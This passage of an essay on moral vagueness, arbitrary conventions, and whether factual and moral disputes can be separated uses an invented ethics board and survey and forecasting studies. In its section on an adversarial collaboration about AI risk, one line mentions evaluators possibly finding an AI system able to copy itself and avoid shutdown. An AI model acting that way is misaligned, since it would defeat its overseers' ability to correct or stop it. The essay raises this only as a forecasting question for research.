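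Most moral boundaries seem to be vague in this way. It is permissible to take a little of a willing donor's blood and wrong to take nearly all of it, but no single drop seems to make the difference. Chloe's limit may be vague too. She may be sure that a 0.1% risk is acceptable and a 1% risk is not, without thinking that anything changes at exactly 0.2%. The term "serious injury" is also vague, which affects both the estimates of risk and the limit.

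*Epistemicists*, such as the philosopher Timothy Williamson, think that every vague word has an exact boundary that nobody can know. On this view, a borderline case involves ordinary uncertainty, but it is hard to say whether that uncertainty is factual or moral. Suppose one option is a borderline case of keeping a promise, worth 1 if it keeps the promise and 0 if it does not, and another option is certain to be worth 0.8. If the doubt is factual and the odds are even, the first option has an expected value of 0.5, so one should choose the second. If the doubt is moral, Williams and other externalists think it should not affect the decision. The right choice then depends on whether the first option is in fact worth 1 or 0, which the person can't know. Williams leans towards calling the doubt factual but knows of no compelling argument either way.

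Some borderline cases differ from ordinary uncertainty. Suppose someone cannot decide whether a donation would do more good at an arts charity or at a charity for the homeless. If she were just unsure which was better, and the two had exactly equal expected value, an extra penny for one of them would settle the matter, but it doesn't.

Williams considers two other promising approaches. On one, truth comes in degrees, and a person should choose the option that is permissible to the highest degree. This correctly favours a clearly permissible option over a borderline one, and a borderline option over a clearly wrong one.

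On the other view, a person may choose any option that is not clearly impermissible, but she has to make a judgement call and keep to it. Otherwise she could do clearly worse by her own standards. Suppose she thinks it is indeterminate whether $100 for the arts is better than $90 for the homeless, and whether $90 for the homeless is better than $80 for the arts. If she judged on Monday that the $90 was better than the $100, and on Tuesday that the $80 was better than the $90, she might switch each time and end up giving $20 less to the arts for nothing. Williams adds that a good person will still choose a clearly permissible option when there is one, because a judgement call could as easily have gone the other way.

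### Agreeing on an arbitrary line

A group can sometimes do better by agreeing on a rule than by making a series of judgement calls. Dougherty (2016), in *Moral Indeterminacy, Normative Powers and Convention*, imagines a neighbourhood with no rule about noisy parties. Noise is clearly permissible at 8 p.m. and clearly wrong at 3 a.m., but 11.30 p.m. is a borderline case. If all the residents agree that parties may be noisy until midnight, the uncertainty disappears. Midnight is somewhat arbitrary, but by agreeing to it the residents have given up their claims to quiet before then and taken on a duty to be quiet afterwards.

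A convention can have the same effect without a meeting. If every party happens to end at midnight, and everyone comes to accept this and knows that the others do, they have in effect agreed. There is no such agreement if the neighbours only put up with the noise and partly resent it.

This power has limits. If an oppressed group has learned to accept its treatment, that acceptance does not make the treatment permissible. People also cannot waive claims that belong to someone else, so a majority cannot give up a minority's claims, though the minority may have accepted majority rule as a way to settle such matters. If it is indeterminate whether a foetus is a person, no agreement between adults can make it clearly permissible to end its life, although they could agree to stricter duties than they had before. *Moral powers and the moral community* (Cruft, 2023) reports a more ambitious proposal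 from the philosopher Henry Richardson, who thinks a moral community can help to determine what is right where its existing norms leave the matter open.

Suppose the whole board thought a 0.2% risk was clearly acceptable, a 0.4% risk was clearly too high, and the risks in between were borderline. It could set a limit of 0.3%. Anyone who said this was the wrong limit would have to take a side on a question with no determinate answer. A fixed limit would also prevent members from judging each trial by how much they liked the researchers. But on Dougherty's account, the board could only bind itself to reject trials above 0.3%. It could not make a 0.25% risk clearly permissible, because the claims at stake belong to the volunteers, who would have to waive them.

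This defence of an arbitrary line does not apply to the board's dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the most disputed moral questions often don't seem vague, since competent people would probably notice a borderline case and avoid taking a confident view. Ben is confident that a 1% risk is permissible, and Chloe is confident that it is wrong. A limit halfway between theirs would be a compromise, and at least one of them would think it was clearly in the wrong place.

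## Whether factual and moral disputes can be separated in practice

A board could ask epidemiologists for the injury rate and then vote on the limit. This works as intended only if the epidemiologists' opinion of the trial does not affect their estimate and the voters do not adjust the limit to get the verdict they want. In the invented case, Ana, Ben and Chloe keep the two judgements separate. Psychologists and political scientists have studied the extent to which real people do this.

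### Whether better information would end most moral disputes

Many moral realists think that people often disagree about morality only because they disagree about the facts. The philosopher Richard Boyd wrote in 1988 that agreement on the facts would remove almost all the moral disagreements of ordinary life. Ralph Wedgwood applies this idea to Aristotle, who he says defended some forms of slavery because he believed non-Greeks were so mentally inferior that slavery was good for them. Modern evidence refutes that belief. If this view of moral disagreement is right, a divided group mainly needs better information, and an expert panel could resolve most of its disagreements.

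Smyth (2019), in *Moral disagreement and non-moral ignorance*, argues that factual ignorance almost always fails to explain the moral disagreements that matter most, such as those about slavery and equality. One reason is that some claims that sound factual are really moral. Both sides in the abortion debate may agree that it is wrong to kill a person, but their moral views affect whom they call a person. The twelfth-century abbot Peter the Venerable doubted that Jews were human. He addressed them directly, so he can't have thought they were too unintelligent to understand him. He called them inhuman because they denied that Jesus was the son of God. No factual correction would have changed his view, since he was right that they denied it.

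Smyth's other reason is that people often reach a moral view first and find facts to support it later. Someone who wants to exterminate cockroaches because they spread disease would probably still want to after learning that cockroaches don't. The death penalty is a standard example of a moral dispute that depends on facts, but Smyth doubts that many people would change sides if their opponents turned out to be right about deterrence, because supporters mostly want retribution and opponents mostly feel compassion.

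To illustrate the scale of the problem, Smyth supposes that 75% of moral beliefs come from intuition and 25% from factual beliefs. For two people's beliefs chosen at random:

- Both come from intuition = 0.75 × 0.75 = about 56%
- Both come from factual beliefs = 0.25 × 0.25 = about 6%
- One comes from each = about 38%

Better information could clearly resolve only the 6%. The 75% is an assumption, though Smyth considers it cautious. His reason is that the psychologist Jonathan Haidt attributes the great majority of moral judgements to intuition. The calculation also assumes that the two people's beliefs are independent and that the odds are the same for every issue, but disputes about the risk of vaccine trials may depend on facts far more often than disputes about slavery.

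### Correcting a fact and measuring the policy view

Experiments that correct a factual belief are a more direct test. If people hold a policy view because of the belief, correcting the belief should change the view.

Americans greatly overestimate the number of immigrants in their country. In one study that the political scientist John Sides describes in Good Authority, they put the foreign-born share of the population at 28% when it was 12%. *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration*, by Hopkins, Sides and Citrin, reports seven survey experiments over 11 years that tested whether such mistakes matter. In each, a randomly chosen part of a nationally representative sample received accurate information.

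In one experiment, estimates of the immigrant share of the population fell by 6 percentage points among participants who saw the correct figure and by 11 among those whom the researchers explicitly corrected, according to a summary by Sides in Hot Air's *Americans vastly overestimate the number of immigrants* (2018). But participants did not consistently change their minds about the effects of immigration or whether the government should allow more of it. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that people's attitudes may lead them to overestimate the number of immigrants, rather than the reverse.

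Because the researchers assigned the information at random, this is good evidence that most people's views do not depend on the number of immigrants. Other facts may matter more. PsyPost's *Researchers uncover a simple way to positively affect attitudes towards immigration* describes a study in which half the participants learned the correct answers to five questions, including how many immigrants were unemployed or in prison. They became more supportive of legal immigrants and less likely to say that immigrants had brought the country more disadvantages than advantages. In *Informing Voters About Immigration Policy Fosters Pro-immigration Views*, Kustov and Landgrave (2023) found that telling participants in a national survey how hard it is to immigrate legally increased their support for more open policies. They think earlier corrections may have failed because the facts were not relevant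 enough.

Even correcting a relevant fact may not change people's attitudes. In *Why Does Corrective Information Have a Muted Effect on Immigration Attitudes?*, Rovelo, Hyde and Landgrave (2026) gave Americans accurate information about Mexican immigrants' use of welfare, a common objection to immigration. Attitudes again changed little. The researchers connect this with motivated reasoning and "shifting goalposts", in which people who lose one argument turn to another.

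A small effect also has a less cynical explanation. Suppose Chloe had thought the injury rate was 5% and then learned that it was 1%. She would still refuse the trial, because both figures are above her limit of 0.2%. An experimenter who saw her estimate fall and her verdict stay the same might wrongly conclude that she did not care about the risk. The experimenter could avoid this mistake by asking her in advance what estimate would change her mind, then checking whether she kept to her answer.

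### Moral arguments that change factual beliefs

Moral views can also affect what people believe about the facts. In *What Dilemma?*, Liu and Ditto (2013) surveyed more than 1,500 people about the death penalty, embryonic stem cell research, "enhanced" interrogation and condom education in high schools. Participants judged whether each practice was right or wrong in itself, for example whether the death penalty is wrong even if it prevents violent crime. They then answered questions about each practice's costs and benefits. On all four issues, the more immoral people thought a practice was, the more harm and the less good they expected from it. Few saw a trade-off between doing what was right and getting good results.

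The survey could not show which belief came first, since people might call the death penalty wrong because they think it doesn't work. Liu and Ditto therefore asked participants for their moral and factual beliefs about the death penalty before and after reading one of two essays. One argued that it was inherently right and the other that it was inherently wrong. Neither mentioned deterrence, wrongful convictions or any other effect. Yet people who read the essay against the death penalty became more inclined to believe that it killed innocent people and failed to prevent crime, while those who read the other essay became less inclined to believe these things.

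In *Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity*, Liu, Wojcik and Ditto report the survey's pattern for other issues, including global warming, vegetarianism and same-sex marriage, and even for the imaginary case of pushing a large man in front of a trolley to save others. People who thought this was wrong also thought that his body was less likely to stop the trolley and that he would suffer more. These results extend the survey but do not repeat the essay experiment, which is stronger evidence but covered only one issue. Some of the essay's readers may also have assumed that anyone who argued so firmly against the death penalty must think it ineffective. The experiment shows that a moral argument can change factual beliefs, but does not compare this effect with that of good evidence.

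Judgements about causes can change in the same way. In a 1992 study by the psychologist Mark Alicke, participants read about a young man who had a car accident while hurrying home. They considered him more responsible for causing it if he was rushing to hide cocaine from his parents than if he was rushing to hide their anniversary present. Similarly, someone who disapproved of a vaccine trial might be quicker to conclude that it had caused a volunteer's illness.

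People do not always think it is a mistake to let morality influence their factual beliefs. *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief* describes three studies in which participants accepted moral considerations as legitimate grounds for believing things that the evidence did not support. For instance, someone might think that a good person should believe in a friend's innocence.

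This makes it harder to tell what a dispute is about, even in Mulligan's example of climate policy. *What is right is right* (Ringel, Rodriguez and Ditto, 2018) cites a poll in which 92% of Democrats but only 52% of Republicans saw solid evidence of global warming. If disliking a policy makes people doubt the evidence for it, some of that gap results from the political dispute. Pacific Standard's *Red 'Facts,' Blue 'Facts'* quotes Liu and Ditto's conclusion that, in moral reasoning, "a clean separation of opinion and fact may be difficult to achieve".

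### A factual dispute that experts could not settle

Even people who work hard to resolve a factual dispute may fail. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. The 169 participants were experts in the relevant fields and *superforecasters*, generalists with excellent records of prediction. They had incentives to share their best arguments and four months to discuss them. But *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views.

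The institute tried again in 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 experts worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

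| Median forecast | Sceptics | Worried participants |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than humans at over 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so they were not simply misunderstanding each other. They also agreed that AI would become very capable. They looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might change their minds, such as whether evaluators would find an AI system able to copy itself and avoid shutdown. But the answer to one of the best questions would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides. Much of the disagreement came from broader assumptions. The sceptics thought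 that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried participants thought that more intelligent species tend to drive others to extinction.

To move from 0.12% to 20%, the median sceptic would need evidence that is about 200 times more likely if a catastrophe is coming than if it is not. Repeated vaccine trials could provide evidence that strong in Ana and Chloe's dispute, but nobody can repeat this century to measure how often AI causes a catastrophe.

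The project shows that a dispute about facts can persist through weeks of careful discussion. But it was small, and the organisers deliberately chose people who disagreed strongly, so we can't infer from it how often experts fail to agree.

Later events have not settled it either. Answers are now available for 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so by more. For example, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. But across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with their beliefs about long-term risks.

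The tournament also somewhat supports pooling estimates. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's, although it was no better than assuming that current trends would continue.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports on a separate survey from May and June 2026, in which experts and superforecasters both thought a major harmful event caused by AI was more likely than not by 2050. But such an event is much less extreme than an existential catastrophe, so the groups could agree about it and still disagree widely about the original question.

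### Whether people treat moral claims as facts

How people respond to a vote on a moral limit may depend on whether they think the limit is a matter of fact. In 2008, the psychologists Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley asked people about scientific facts, moral claims, social conventions and tastes, including whether two people who disagreed could both be right. Participants treated many moral claims as almost as objective as scientific facts, but treated contested ones, such as claims about abortion, more like opinions.

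In 2012 Goodwin and Darley reported that people see a moral claim as more objective when they think others agree with it. People who saw a claim as objective were also less open to anyone who disagreed. Other researchers, including Thomas Pölzler and Jennifer Wright, later gave participants more answers to choose from, and most participants rejected objective moral truth. The results depend heavily on how researchers ask the question.

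In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested what people do when they learn that others disagree. They used 135 dilemmas from a Reddit forum whose users describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were at fault. One user, for example, had not told a partner about being a millionaire. The 2,159 participants each judged two dilemmas and rated their confidence. Most then saw a summary of the forum's opinions, without any arguments, before judging the dilemmas again.

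| What participants saw | Changed their verdict or became less confident | Kept their verdict and became more confident |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about other people's opinions | 5.3% | 8.6% |
| How certain each side was | 10.6% | 25.6% |
| How many people took each side | 15.9% | 25.9% |
| Both | 12.1% | 20.9% |

(The last column leaves out anyone who was already as confident as the scale allowed.)

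When participants saw only how certain each side was, certainty on either side tended to draw them towards that side. When they also saw how many people took each side, their opponents' certainty no longer had a clear effect, but certainty on their own side still made them less likely to waver. This could help a minority resist pressure, but it could also make people less likely to correct a mistake.

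Participants may have treated other people's verdicts as evidence about a moral truth, or they may have wanted to fit in. Some may have changed their minds about the facts, since a short account of a quarrel leaves out much of what the people in it knew and intended. Participants also had little at stake in strangers' quarrels, so the effect might be smaller for a limit that board members had thought about for years.

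### An expert panel on the risk and a vote on the limit

If moral views affect factual beliefs, a group has a reason to assign the factual and moral questions to different people, even when nobody would misreport the facts on purpose. But experts have moral views too, so choosing a panel whose members disagree about what is morally permissible would make it less likely that they all err in the same direction.

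The panel also needs a question that contains no hidden moral judgement. "Is the trial safe?" is partly a question about how much risk is acceptable. The board could instead ask how many of every 1,000 volunteers would spend more than a week in hospital or suffer permanent damage. Deciding which injuries to count is partly a moral question, so it belongs with the vote on the limit.

The question put to voters can also contain a hidden factual question. *Alternative Types of Ambiguity and their Effects on Climate Change Regulation* presents a model in which society chooses a desired level of greenhouse gas emissions, experts supply probabilities, and a policymaker tries to reach that level. But people cannot sensibly choose a level of emissions without some idea of how much damage it would do, which is a question for the experts. Letting people vote on how much damage is acceptable, and having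 experts work out the corresponding emissions, would separate the moral question from the factual one more cleanly.

The model also assumes that experts know the true probabilities. When they disagree, someone has to combine their estimates. Suppose voters set a 5% limit on the risk of a catastrophe, and a panel's two members estimate that risk at 0.12% and 20%. With equal weights, linear pooling gives about 10% and geometric pooling about 1.7%, so the choice of method would determine whether the risk exceeds the limit. The group should therefore choose the method before it sees the estimates. If the panel instead reported both figures, the voters would have to decide how cautious to be, and part of the factual dispute would become a moral one.

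Some people may not accept the panel. *The Problem (and the Value) of Radical Moral Disagreement* (Lyreskog, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025) points out that people in the most bitter moral disputes, such as those over lockdowns and vaccine mandates, often disagree about which sources to trust as well as about the facts. Letting each side choose some of the experts might help, but only if both choose people with real expertise.

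Voters who already know the estimate can also choose a limit to suit the verdict they want, as Ana could by pretending to accept Ben's limit. There is evidence that people apply moral principles selectively. Ringel and colleagues describe a 2009 experiment in which participants decided whether to sacrifice one man to save 100 musicians. Liberals were more willing to sacrifice a white man to save members of the Harlem Jazz Orchestra than a black man to save members of the New York Philharmonic, and they appealed to the rule against killing mainly in the second case. Conservatives treated the two cases more evenly, but in another study they were more forgiving of civilian deaths caused by American forces than of those caused by Iraqi forces.

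A board could reduce this problem by setting the limit before the panel reports, and by collecting the votes before anyone sees the tally. It could also set one limit for all trials over several years, since voters would find it harder to predict which trials the limit would affect. But people sometimes have good reasons to reconsider a principle after seeing its consequences. If Chloe learned that her limit would end research on a deadly disease, she might conclude that it was too strict, and she would not necessarily be changing it just to get the result she wanted. The board could hold a new vote and apply the result only to later trials, but it would then have to decide the current trial by a limit that most members no longer accepted.
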